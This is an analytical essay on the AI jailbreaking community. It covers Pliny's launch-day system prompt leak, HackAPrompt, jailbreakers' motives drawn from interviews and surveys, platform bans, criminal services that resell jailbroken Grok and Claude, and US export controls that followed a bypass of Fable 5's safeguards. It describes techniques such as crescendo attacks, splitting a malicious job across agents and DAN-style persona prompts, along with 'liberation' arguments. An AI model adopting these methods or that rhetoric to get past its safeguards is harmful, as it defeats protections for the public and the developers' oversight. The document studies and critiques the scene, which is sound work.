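This is about two hours and 13 minutes. It measures the time until Pliny posted, so the extraction itself must have been faster.

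But a system prompt leak is not the kind of jailbreak that worried governments in June, because it doesn't show that the model will help with an attack. Nobody has a well-documented claim to the first jailbreak of Fable 5.2.

The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in the middle of the month. Jailbreaking was still a concern. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, covers the models' resistance to jailbreaks, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the subject its own section. Better safeguards might explain the lack of a famous break, but people may also have reported their findings privately or posted them in places that few outsiders read. The audience also had other things to discuss. By 27 November, many users were complaining that Astra misunderstood what they wanted, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart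 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Other ways to earn respect

Few people can win a launch race, and the scene would be tiny if nothing else counted.

Jailbreakers value having had an idea first, sometimes long after the model launch at which they used it. On Latent Space, Pliny and John V discussed "crescendo" attacks, in which a user starts with harmless messages and gradually works up to the forbidden request. According to the show notes, these were obvious to hackers years before academics "discovered" them. "Years" is an exaggeration, since Microsoft researchers described crescendo attacks in April 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. The complaint is still understandable, because a trick that people share on Discord may lack the date and named authors that an academic paper has.

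The show notes also credit Pliny with predicting, eleven months before Anthropic disclosed such a case, that attackers would split a malicious job among several AI agents, each with too small a part to recognise the whole. The prediction is arguably more impressive than a fast jailbreak, because it required understanding how people would misuse the technology.

Wit helps a prompt spread, as it did with DAN. People who just want an answer care more about reliability, and a dull prompt that worked could do very well on Jailbreak Chat. Experienced members of BASI can also earn gratitude by teaching beginners.

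Giving credit is harder when jailbreakers copy each other's prompts. People who know how Alex Albert built on Vaibhav Kumar's idea can credit both, but there is no similar record of what most people who reworded DAN in Reddit comments contributed. Pliny's decorative divider partly solves this problem because it identifies the source even when someone copies the prompt without Pliny's name.

#### HackAPrompt

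Contests offer clearer proof. About 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts to the first HackAPrompt, in 2023, according to the organisers. Entrants had to make a model produce the exact phrase "I have been PWNED" despite instructions meant to prevent it. Harder levels and shorter prompts earned more points.

The contest avoided most of the arguments that follow a post on X because the organisers chose the model, a program could check the phrase, and nobody had to hide the answer, which was harmless. The length rule also rewarded a different skill from the one behind that year's sprawling persona prompts. But the contest mainly tested whether people could override a developer's instructions. A high rank was good evidence of that ability, but it didn't show that someone could get dangerous information out of a model with strong safety training.

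#### BT6

Pliny and John V's testing group, BT6, is much more exclusive than the BASI server. According to Latent Space, BT6 admitted its members in two groups and vetted them for both skill and integrity.

A leaderboard can measure skill, but somebody has to judge integrity, which gives an advantage to people whom existing members already know or can ask about. Because members' integrity has been judged, membership is also useful as a reference. A company that wants its model attacked needs people who will find the weaknesses and won't misuse them, and it has little chance of checking a pseudonymous stranger on its own.

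Turning down money can also add to a reputation. Pliny declined Anthropic's reward in 2025, and both leaders of BT6 have refused work for large companies. These refusals support their claim to care about openness, though refusing is easier for people who have other offers.

### From reputation to a career

Pliny's rise shows how one kind of attention leads to another. Through posts on X, Pliny met the friends who started BASI, and the GPT-4o jailbreak led to an interview with VentureBeat, which called Pliny the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT. By then Pliny was also doing paid red teaming. In 2025 TIME listed Pliny among the 100 most influential people in AI. By the time of the Fable 5 claim, Pliny's audience included journalists, and a post could become news in another language within two days.

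It's impossible to tell how much of Pliny's status came from being first, because Pliny also published a large collection of prompts, ran a server and gave quotable interviews. A slower jailbreaker who did all of that might have done nearly as well, although the launch posts gave reporters an obvious reason to call.

Albert took a different route to Anthropic, mainly organising and explaining other people's prompts. He and Pliny appear in Mowshowitz's account of the Fable 5.2 launch. Albert, speaking for Anthropic, posted about the model's skill with robots about 11 minutes after the company's launch post, and Pliny's leak came two hours later.

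The success of two people is little evidence of anyone else's chances. Most of BASI's members will never get an interview or a contract, and many don't want one. But a beginner who looks at the scene's celebrities will see the people who benefited from publicity, and could easily overestimate the odds of doing the same.

### Who gets no credit

People who report a weakness privately may get nothing they can show to others. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also began taking reports of possible jailbreaks involving cyberattacks through a programme on HackerOne, a website where people report security flaws to companies. Anthropic reviews each submission, and a researcher might earn its respect this way, but followers on X won't know about it unless somebody tells them.

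The Amazon researchers are an extreme case. Their report led to the suspension of one of the world's most capable models, which no jailbreak screenshot had done before, but Anthropic didn't name them in its account. Some people then credited Pliny. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for a similar pattern in science, in which the most famous of several contributors to a discovery tends to get the recognition. The Fable 5 rumour went further, since there is no evidence that Pliny contributed to the suspension.

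Kumar, who had tried to warn OpenAI privately, is also much less well known than Albert, who published without doing so.

Researchers can remove credit even when they mean well. The anonymity of Shen and colleagues' dataset protects people who never agreed to be in a study, but someone who wrote one of the most effective prompts of 2023 can't use it to prove they did.

The race to break a new model favours people who are awake and free when it launches. The same calculation that dates Pliny's leak puts Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 at about 11 on a Monday morning in San Francisco. It was almost three on Tuesday morning in Beijing, and Pliny had already posted the system prompt by the time most jailbreakers there got up.

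## What jailbreakers say they want

Very few jailbreakers become famous or get paid for it, so most must have other reasons. When researchers and journalists asked, jailbreakers gave reasons ranging from having a laugh to warning people that an AI company might get everyone killed.

### The first interviews

For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had attacked language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was at most two months old, and recorded 1,603 minutes of video, nearly an hour per person. To find participants, they contacted the people who posted most about the subject on Twitter, Discord and Slack, then asked each one to suggest others.

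The participants included a distinguished engineer, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates. Some agreed to let the researchers thank them by name, including the bloggers Simon Willison and Zvi Mowshowitz.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what people say instead of starting with a hypothesis. They marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts with 265 tags, such as "motivation: curiosity" and "metaphor: cooking", and then grouped the tags. The method is good for finding the range of reasons people have but can't show how common each one is, and the researchers mostly avoid giving numbers.

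Participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking. Others preferred "scrying" or "spellcasting". The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM means large language model) and identified five characteristics of the activity.

The practice is limit-seeking, because people are trying to get something the model's makers didn't want it to produce. It is non-malicious. It is also manual, because people write the prompts themselves rather than using a program. It is a team effort, since even strangers borrow each other's prompts, and participants were careful to credit other people's ideas. It also calls for an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together and see what happens without knowing why.

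Of the terms used to describe jailbreaking, "manual" has become the least accurate. By June 2026, Pliny was describing a team of AI agents that had carried out the jailbreak attempts on Claude Fable 5.

### Fun, worry and work

Most of the participants attacked models just for fun. They challenged themselves, for example, to get a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead, and one of them gave these challenges to friends and family. The same person once wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax. The model instead wrote a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, which turned out to be more entertaining.

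Curiosity was hard to separate from fun. One participant would wonder whether a model could do something, start trying different wordings, and spend an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error".

Many participants were also worried. One wanted people to see that a model's safeguards would fail as soon as a clever opponent attacked them, and especially wanted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to stop believing he could control increasingly powerful AI. Another had explained prompt injection to someone who had found a website that generated illustrated children's stories. When that person tried it, the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

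Participants disagreed about which harms mattered. Several doubted that offensive language, which got the most press coverage, was the most serious problem. From these conversations, Inie and colleagues drew a distinction between the person who writes a prompt and the person who is affected by the result. Someone who spends 20 messages coaxing an insult out of a chatbot in private will hardly be shocked by it, but if the same person tricks a social media bot into insulting a stranger, the stranger is the one harmed.

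Some participants had professional reasons. A few already worked on companies' red teams, and a language researcher thought staying employable required understanding these models quickly. Others enjoyed the social credit. One participant asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

The same person often had several of these motives. The participant who described the trance also said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." A single answer is therefore not enough to classify a jailbreaker as an idealist, a player or a careerist.

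### Spells and demons

The talk of magic began partly as a joke. One participant traced it to group chats on Twitter, where people called prompts "spells" and models "demons". The study's title comes from the same participant, who said that the opening lines of a prompt set the scene and summon the demon, and the rest makes it do what the writer wants.

The joke also described the work fairly well. An engineer can usually explain why each part of a machine is there, but someone who finds that a model complies when a prompt is in capital letters may not know why the trick works or whether it will work tomorrow. Some participants spoke of having a "toolbox" of techniques, but others rejected the word because people know what a tool is for. The participant who talked about demons compared the techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

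This participant also thought that calling a prompt a spell kept people honest. It reminded them that "you're just messing around with things you don't understand", and made it harder for them to believe their own hype about what the models could do. The argument works as long as the speaker is joking about their own ignorance, though magical language usually makes a thing sound more powerful. A technical-sounding explanation, by contrast, can persuade both speaker and listener that somebody knows what is going on.

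Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the habit. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that more senior interviewees were more likely to talk this way. With only 28 interviews, this is more an impression than a finding, but it fits the argument, since senior people would have been most aware of how much nobody could explain.

The protection lasts only while people are joking. A demon has a will of its own, so someone who takes the word literally may conclude that the chatbot has one too. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that BASI's ultimate goal was to bring together the wisest "AI incantors" and "manifest" a benevolent superintelligence. Pliny may have been half joking, but was using the vocabulary of magic to express an enormous hope for AI, almost the opposite of the use the earlier participant had recommended.

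### How far to trust the study

The least secure finding is that these people meant no harm. The researchers looked for people who posted their attacks openly, which a fraudster has good reason to avoid. They also relied on participants' own accounts of their intentions, and the paper acknowledges that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime.

Another problem is that Inie and colleagues treat red teaming as inherently non-malicious and say that people who kept their methods secret would not fit the term. If two people used the same jailbreak to get the same scam email, and one posted a screenshot of it as a warning while the other sent it to a thousand pensioners, only the first would be a red teamer. Red teaming defined this way would be non-malicious however many scammers the researchers had met.

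The researchers are open about this choice, but it can easily get lost in a summary. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, published by NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, lists "never malicious" among the characteristics the study identified. A reader could easily take that as a finding about people who jailbreak chatbots.

After the first few interviews, the two original researchers invited one of the participants to join them because of his knowledge of the social questions involved, and he helped analyse the interviews. This was evidently Stray, since the acknowledgements list him among the participants. He probably understood the others better than an outsider would have, but his involvement also meant that a member of the group helped decide how to describe it.

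The study's early date matters most of all. One participant estimated that the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". BASI and the version of DAN with the death threat did not exist yet, and there were no celebrities to imitate. The study is a good account of what the founders said they wanted, but someone who joined a server of 50,000 people in 2026 could start by copying a prompt and might have come for quite different reasons.

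### What ordinary users wanted

A later survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), partly fills the gap. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had ever tried to get the answer anyway. They avoided the word "jailbreaking", which many people might not have applied to themselves.

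Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 231 (28%) had tried at least once. The reasons were almost evenly divided, and people could give more than one:

| Reason | People | Share of those who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what the chatbot could do | 129 | 56% |
| Entertainment | 121 | 52% |
| Getting specific information | 120 | 52% |

Curiosity and fun were therefore common motives well beyond the people who post about jailbreaking. But half of these users also wanted the answer itself, which was not among the main motives in the earlier interviews. This makes sense, since someone who only wants an answer has no need to join a Discord server or talk to a researcher.

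Two respondents added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. The other felt that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Both would count as jailbreakers in this survey, although they may only have rephrased a question and may not have succeeded. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would usually be a better description.

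The even split also partly reflects the questionnaire's design. It listed three reasons and left a space for others, and one of the three was included only because people who tested an early draft suggested it. Anyone motivated by distrust of AI companies or the hope of attention would have had to write that in, so the survey can't show that such motives are rare.

Both studies found more men than women among jailbreakers. Women made up 42% of the regular chatbot users in the survey but only 26% of those who had tried to get around a refusal. In the interviews, at least 24 of the 28 participants were men, partly because eight of the 12 people who weren't men turned the researchers down.

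### Distrust, adult content and a bad conscience

The Guardian's 2026 profiles of jailbreakers include motives that neither study covers well. David McCarthy, who runs a Discord server for jailbreakers, distrusts Sam Altman and dislikes filters on what a chatbot may say.

Altman had also come up in the interviews three years earlier, when a participant made almost the opposite complaint. That participant feared that OpenAI had too little control over its models, and broke the safeguards to prove it, while McCarthy objects to the control. The two could post identical screenshots even though one wants stronger safeguards and the other wants none.

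McCarthy can reasonably object to one executive deciding what hundreds of millions of people can ask, but his distrust of Altman isn't evidence against any particular filter. A rule against helping someone make a nerve agent would be good even if someone he distrusts had written it. His objection applies better to refusals that mainly protect a company's image, and it is at least as good a reason for outside scrutiny of the rules as for breaking them.

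Some members of McCarthy's server want adult content, while others want to know why a chatbot refused them. A company could satisfy the second group without relaxing any rule by having the chatbot give a clear reason. A very precise reason, though, might also help someone get around the rule. If the chatbot had misunderstood the request, as the survey participant believed, an explanation would at least show the user what to correct.

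Another jailbreaker in the Guardian's portraits, Tagliabue, wants to make models safer, but was distressed after manipulating one. People who describe jailbreaking as a game seldom mention this kind of distress. It may not be unusual, since about half of the prompts that Gasmi and colleagues found on Discord used psychological pressure. A person writing such a prompt has to practise being manipulative, and the model's replies can read much like those of a person giving in.

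Tagliabue's distress matters for employers, because a red teamer may need support after this kind of work whether or not the model can suffer. The distress doesn't establish that the model suffered, since people also cry over characters they know are fictional.

### Pliny's philosophy

Pliny has done more than most jailbreakers to turn motives into principles, first in the 2024 interview with VentureBeat and then on two podcasts in December 2025.

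#### Being told no

Pliny told VentureBeat that being forbidden to do something reliably made Pliny obsessed with doing it. Each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company with far more money and researchers.

Pliny's dislike of being told no explains the jailbreaking but does little to justify it. A chatbot's refusal is rarely a judgment on the person asking, because the company has to write one set of rules for millions of strangers and can't tell whether a question about explosives comes from Pliny or from someone planning an attack. Disliking refusals is also as good a reason to break a sensible rule as a silly one. If anything, it leads jailbreakers towards the subjects that companies guard most carefully, because those make the best victories.

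The same stubbornness is useful in a tester. Someone who politely gives up after the first refusal will not find many weaknesses.

#### Freedom of thought

By 2025 Pliny was describing a broader goal, saying on Latent Space that liberation was "not just about the models, it's about our minds too". Pliny argued that people and AI would become so closely connected that limits on one would limit the other. Pliny also said jailbreaking was about freedom of information and speech.

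If most people read, write and argue with the help of a few chatbots, a subject those chatbots avoid may gradually become harder to think about, even if nobody bans it. This is a serious worry, especially for politics, religion, sex and medicine, where people have good reasons to explore views that a cautious company would prefer to avoid.

The argument that refusals restrict free thought is much weaker for the subjects that companies guard most heavily. A person can think freely about chemical weapons, their history and whether any state should have them, without a tested procedure for making one. Someone who is refused can also still turn to books, search engines and other people, at least for now.

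A jailbreak also doesn't remove outside influence on the answer. DAN's opinions on the Kennedy assassination came from a character designed to sound daring. Someone worried about a company shaping their thoughts should be almost as wary of a stranger's prompt.

#### Guardrails for show

Pliny's most important claim is that guardrails, the restrictions companies put on their models, do very little for safety. In 2024 Pliny called them "relatively fruitless". Pliny argued more fully on Latent Space that there are practically endless ways to phrase a request, and that the number grows as companies add images, tools and other features, so defenders are "fighting against infinity". Pliny also thinks that an experienced attacker who gets stuck will just switch to another model, and that every extra layer of guardrails makes a model less capable and less creative.

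Pliny concluded that locking down a model helps a company with public relations and business customers but has little to do with real safety, which people should pursue in "meat space", the physical world. TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), an AI-written summary of the other podcast, makes much the same argument. The Latent Space show notes call guardrails "security theater", meaning precautions that look impressive and achieve little. One of the hosts seems to have introduced that phrase in the conversation, with a comparison to airport pat-downs.

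Pliny's own record is poor evidence that safeguards are theatre. It shows what one of the world's most skilled jailbreakers can do, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it stops only people with less skill, time or patience. The filters in Anthropic's 2025 challenge failed within a week, but they stopped nearly everyone who tried to break them.

The argument about switching models depends on which other models are available. It holds for the exploit in the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, because weaker models could also write it. But when a guarded model is ahead of the rest, an attacker who switches gets less help, and defenders gain time until the other models catch up. That could be only months, but it is still useful if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

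Pliny may be right that restrictions can make models worse. The evidence offered on the podcast was a claim, without figures, that companies that care less about guardrails seem to do better on benchmarks for the size of their models. Those companies might differ in many other ways. Restrictions can also become less disruptive, as when Anthropic's 2026 filters refused fewer requests than the previous version.

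Safety measures in the physical world are a good idea, and they can be used alongside filters. A government can control the sale of dangerous chemicals while an AI company refuses to explain how to use them, and each measure prevents some harm that the other doesn't.

Pliny's defence of jailbreaking is also hard to reconcile with this claim. In 2024 Pliny called public jailbreaking a service to AI companies and the best chance of finding and patching dangerous weaknesses. If guardrails are nearly useless, patching them isn't much of a service. Pliny came closer to resolving this in 2025 by distinguishing between the model and the system around it. On contract work, Pliny said, the BT6 group avoids changing a model's personality and looks for holes that could, for example, let an agent leak "your grandma's credit card information". It recommends fixing the surrounding system before retraining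 the model. This approach is sensible, but it justifies the contract work better than posting jailbreaks on X.

### Three meanings of liberation

When Pliny announces that a model has been "LIBERATED", the word could refer to freeing the user, freeing information or freeing the model. Each aim needs its own argument, and a jailbreak that achieves one may not advance the others.

#### Freeing the user

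Wanting a chatbot to do what its user asks is the easiest motive to defend. An adult who wants a gory scene for a novel gets one, and the consequences fall mainly on that adult. The comparison with jailbreaking an iPhone fits well here, since people who do that also want a product to do what they ask.

The word "freedom" stops fitting when somebody else bears the consequences. The Reddit users who got Gemini to create images of real women in bikinis gained freedom, but the women had to live with the results. Inie and colleagues' distinction between the person who writes the prompt and the person who lives with the result is more useful here.

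#### Freeing information

The Guardian's *The AI jailbreakers*, a podcast episode with the journalist Jamie Bartlett, describes people who see AI companies' decisions as "a kind of information jail". The image has some technical basis. A researcher named Singh explained in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that safety training changes how a model expresses things but does not remove what it has learned about bombs. A jailbreak can therefore draw out information the model has already learned.

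But most of the information a jailbreak gets out of a model came from public text, so it was often free already. The jailbreak adds convenience and an explanation pitched at the user's level, which can matter a great deal to a beginner. The answer may be wrong, and it stays in one person's chat unless that person publishes it. Leaking a system prompt frees information much more clearly, because it makes public a text that a company had kept to itself. The chatbot still follows the same rules afterwards, though, so the leak doesn't make the user any freer.

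#### Freeing the model

Pliny also seems to mean the word literally. In 2024 Pliny said that finding a jailbreak felt like "liberating the AI" and that removing its "chains" might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

Today's jailbreaks don't free the model. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user meets the same restrictions. Even during the jailbroken conversation, the model is following different instructions, which the jailbreaker chose, so a chatbot that writes gore for a novelist hasn't decided to do so itself.

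The argument about future conflict is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows what a sentient AI would want. But if an AI could resent its restrictions, it could presumably also resent people who lied to it or pressured it to get what they wanted. Tagliabue's unease would then be a better guide than Pliny's celebrations. If it couldn't resent anything, jailbreaking it wouldn't free anyone. People who fear a hostile AI also have a strong reason to want restrictions that work.

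Talk of liberation can also affect how people treat a chatbot's answers. The Guardian's podcast includes a warning that people who think of these systems as human may trust them too much. A user who thinks a jailbreak has released the model's true self may be especially inclined to believe what it writes next.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed seldom talked about setting a model free. Their most common metaphor was a fortress that the attacker tries to enter. The paper gives three examples of participants describing the model as a captive or a servant, and only one is about helping it break out. In another, a participant spoke of wanting to "subjugate" AI agents, then asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous.

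## Rules, bans and the problem of misuse

Jailbreakers can't choose who copies a prompt once they post it. David McCarthy, who runs one of the Discord servers that The Guardian described in 2026, admits somebody could misuse what his members share. He also says he has never seen a prompt dangerous enough to remove.

In December 2025, Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members, and X announced terms that forbid jailbreaking. In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak by barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

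### Rules inside the groups

Volunteer moderators enforce the rules of a subreddit or Discord server, while the platform's staff, whom Reddit calls admins, enforce the rules that cover the whole platform. Discord expects moderators of public servers to handle members' reports themselves and to know when to pass one to the company's safety team. Under Discord's *Community Guidelines*, that team can remove a post, suspend an account, shut down a server or report someone to the police.

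Day to day, then, a jailbreaking server mostly forbids what its moderators choose to forbid. Their written rules are poorly documented, but some of the scene's customs are clear. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed took care to credit one another. Albert wanted people to report leaks of users' private data confidentially, RedTeam Arena's organisers planned to tell developers about weaknesses first, and BT6 vets its members for integrity. (The Discord users who kept the "Anarchy" prompts off public platforms were trying to avoid a patch, which is a different matter.)

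These customs mostly concern who gets credit and who hears about a weakness first. They do little to help a moderator decide whether to delete a prompt.

That decision is hard because most jailbreak prompts are general. The prompt that led the list on Jailbreak Chat in June 2023 ended with a blank for the user's question. A moderator who reads such a prompt sees only a silly story about a chatbot in a special mode. Members fill in the blank later, in private, one with a request for a gory scene and another with a request for a scam email. McCarthy could therefore have hosted several dangerous prompts and still been honest about never having seen one.

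A rule about what output members can post is easier to enforce than a rule about how they use prompts, because a moderator can delete a bomb recipe or an altered photograph of a real woman without guessing what anyone will do with a prompt. But such a rule only controls what appears on the server, so it doesn't protect the woman if a member learns the method there and posts the picture somewhere else.

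### The closing of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025, citing a violation of Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit. According to PiunikaWeb, a user on X complained that Reddit had given no warning.

Rule 8 is an odd choice because a jailbreak is aimed at a chatbot and doesn't stop anybody from using Reddit. Some people guessed that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but their only evidence was that the agreements existed.

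The sexualised images are a more obvious explanation. Users of the subreddit had traded ways to make Gemini put real women into bikinis, as The Star reported from WIRED's investigation. The women had not agreed to this, and Reddit had good reason to want the practice off its site. But the closure notice did not mention images, and Reddit has a separate rule against posting intimate pictures of people without their consent, which would have been the natural one to cite. The images may well have contributed to the decision, but the link is unproven.

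PiunikaWeb said the big platforms seemed to be coordinating to shut down jailbreaking, and added that GitHub was removing repositories. X had announced its new terms only two days before Reddit acted, but the two companies could have made similar decisions without consulting each other, and X's announcement covered many other changes. Any purge on GitHub was also far from complete, since Patsakis and colleagues downloaded four large collections of leaked system prompts from the site the following summer.

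Many of the displaced members went to Discord, and others took their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single owner can shut down. On 20 December, two days after the ban, somebody registered a website with the subreddit's name. URLert, an automated service that profiles websites, describes it as a forum for sharing jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It runs on Lemmy, free software that lets anyone host a Reddit-like forum on their own server. URLert rates the site's traffic as low and ranks it about 1.8 millionth in the world, so it has evidently not replaced the subreddit. It's unclear whether the subreddit's moderators are involved.

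The closure probably affected casual users more than committed hobbyists, who already knew where the Discord servers were. Someone who wanted a single prompt had been able to find the subreddit with a search engine.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

X's new terms, which took effect on 15 January 2026, forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, according to PiunikaWeb. X can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Pliny was among the first to point out the new rules.

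Users had to read X's full terms to find the clause on jailbreaking. In its summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X mentioned only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and told users that they were responsible for their prompts and the output they obtained.

The clause seems meant to protect X's own services, which include Grok. It may not stop people from announcing on X that they have jailbroken another company's model. Pliny announced the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 on X in June, nearly five months after the terms took effect, and was still posting there in November. Either X reads the clause narrowly or it has chosen not to enforce it against one of the scene's most famous members.

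AI companies can close accounts too. OpenAI tells users that it deactivates accounts for breaking its usage policies or terms of service, and its list of common violations includes sexual content, violence and scams. A jailbreaker therefore risks a ban for what the chatbot produces as well as for the trick used to get it. A novelist who jailbreaks ChatGPT to write a sex scene could lose the account, along with the drafts and conversations in it.

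A ban can be a minor expense for a criminal. Trim, a Russian-speaking hacker who sold a tool built on jailbroken Claude, paid a reseller $4 for a key that gave access to the model. If Anthropic cancels a key like that, the buyer can get another. Account bans therefore most affect people who use one account under their own name, and these are mostly not the people a company has most reason to fear.

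### Jailbroken access for sale

In the summer of 2026, security researchers described two sellers, Trim and Kriminal.ai, in detail. Kriminal.ai is a subscription chatbot that resells access to Grok.

#### Kriminal.ai

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal, an AI service advertised on a cybercrime network, resells other companies' models. Its operators had advertised the model as their own and denied that it was a jailbroken version of someone else's. The researchers read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found its suppliers listed by name, mainly Grok. Kriminal adds a jailbreak to each customer's request, passes it to the supplier's model and sells the answer. It also offers Claude for long documents, although the code does not show how it gets access.

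Paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month. Some features are ordinary, but others have plainly criminal uses, such as identity fraud and writing code to attack computers.

Kriminal's homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. A seller has reason to inflate such numbers, but even if they are accurate, they suggest a modest business whose users were trying the product out. ThreatDown did not identify any victims.

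Kriminal would still be difficult to shut down. ThreatDown points out that it rents each part of its business from a different legitimate company. The payment processor can't see what customers are buying, and the company that carries the traffic can't tell what the traffic is for. Grok's rules, updated on 14 August, forbid jailbreaking the model and reselling its answers. On 19 August, SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported no public word on whether the accounts behind the service had faced any action.

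#### Trim

A newcomer to a Russian-language crime forum, using the name Trim, started by giving jailbreaks away. In March 2026 Trim posted a long tutorial there on getting Claude Opus to help with malware. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, dates the post to 13 March. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March but relies on the same research, so one of the dates is probably an error.

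Trim told the forum that the tutorial was meant to earn trust. Pliny and Albert became famous in much the same way, by giving away useful prompts. Another member replied with technical details and confirmed that the methods worked. On 21 June Trim used this reputation to promote a product, an automated tool that scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report in under ten minutes. The first 50 testers got it free, and Trim asked for partners to help make money from it.

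The product combined two AI models with 14 conventional scanning tools, several of which security professionals also use. It is hard to say how much the jailbroken model added. Maor describes what Trim advertised but does not report a test of the tool or name a website that anyone attacked with it.

#### Whether the public groups supplied them

No published evidence ties either seller to BASI, r/ChatGPTJailbreak or any other public jailbreaking group. ThreatDown does not say where Kriminal's jailbreak came from. The prompt is broadly like DAN in that it casts the model as a character with no limits, but after three years of DAN and its imitators, anyone could write one.

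According to the June post, Trim adapted the tool's instructions to Claude Opus 4.8 from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny had published what was supposedly that prompt shortly after Fable 5's release on 9 June. Trim announced the tool less than two weeks later and could easily have copied the prompt from Pliny. But neither Maor nor Mascellino identifies the source of the leak, and a text already in circulation can reach a crime forum by many routes.

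Maor considers the leak enormously significant, because an attacker who knows a model's exact rules can look for ways around each one. That reasoning doesn't fit this case very well. Trim was using the text with a different model, and on 21 June Fable 5 had no users to attack it, since Anthropic had switched it off for everyone nine days earlier. Trim may have wanted a professionally written set of instructions to adapt, in which case Pliny's leak, if it was the source, saved Trim some writing.

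Both reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and both use alarming language. Their evidence of how the two products worked is good, particularly ThreatDown's, because the suppliers' names appear in the code. They offer almost no evidence of how much damage the products did.

### The export controls of June 2026

The most drastic official response to a jailbreak so far came after the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and it had nothing to do with crime forums or hobbyists. On Friday 12 June, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which are legal limits on who may receive a technology.

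The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) noted that this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. The order took effect at once. Because Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality, Americans lost access too.

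#### Two accounts of the dispute

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the company had brushed off the government's concerns and could have avoided the controls by taking those concerns seriously. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI safeguards on 2 June, and according to several people who spoke to Fox Business, the government had warned Anthropic that the release of its latest models would be the order's first test.

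People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. An official said the company had claimed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there had been no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

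The disagreement about the jailbreak itself matters more. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos and only produced routine defensive work. Anthropic has the better evidence, because it named the weaker models that had reproduced the results, which other people can check. The officials gave no comparable detail in public, though they may have had information they couldn't share.

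If the officials' version is even partly right, the jailbreak was only one cause of the order. A company with better relations in Washington might have been allowed to fix the same weakness quietly.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

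On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly when somebody finds a significant jailbreak. The company doesn't describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls, and some of the cooperation began before the dispute. But a jailbreaker who posts a serious method for Claude on X can now expect Anthropic to tell the government about it.

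### Pliny holds one back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but declined to publish it, citing fear of "more model bans".

This was surprising from Pliny, who had turned down Anthropic's money in 2025 over unpublished data. Until June 2026, the usual penalty for publishing a jailbreak was a patch, which Pliny regarded as a small inconvenience. Under the export controls, one person's post might cause everyone, including the jailbreakers, to lose access to a model.

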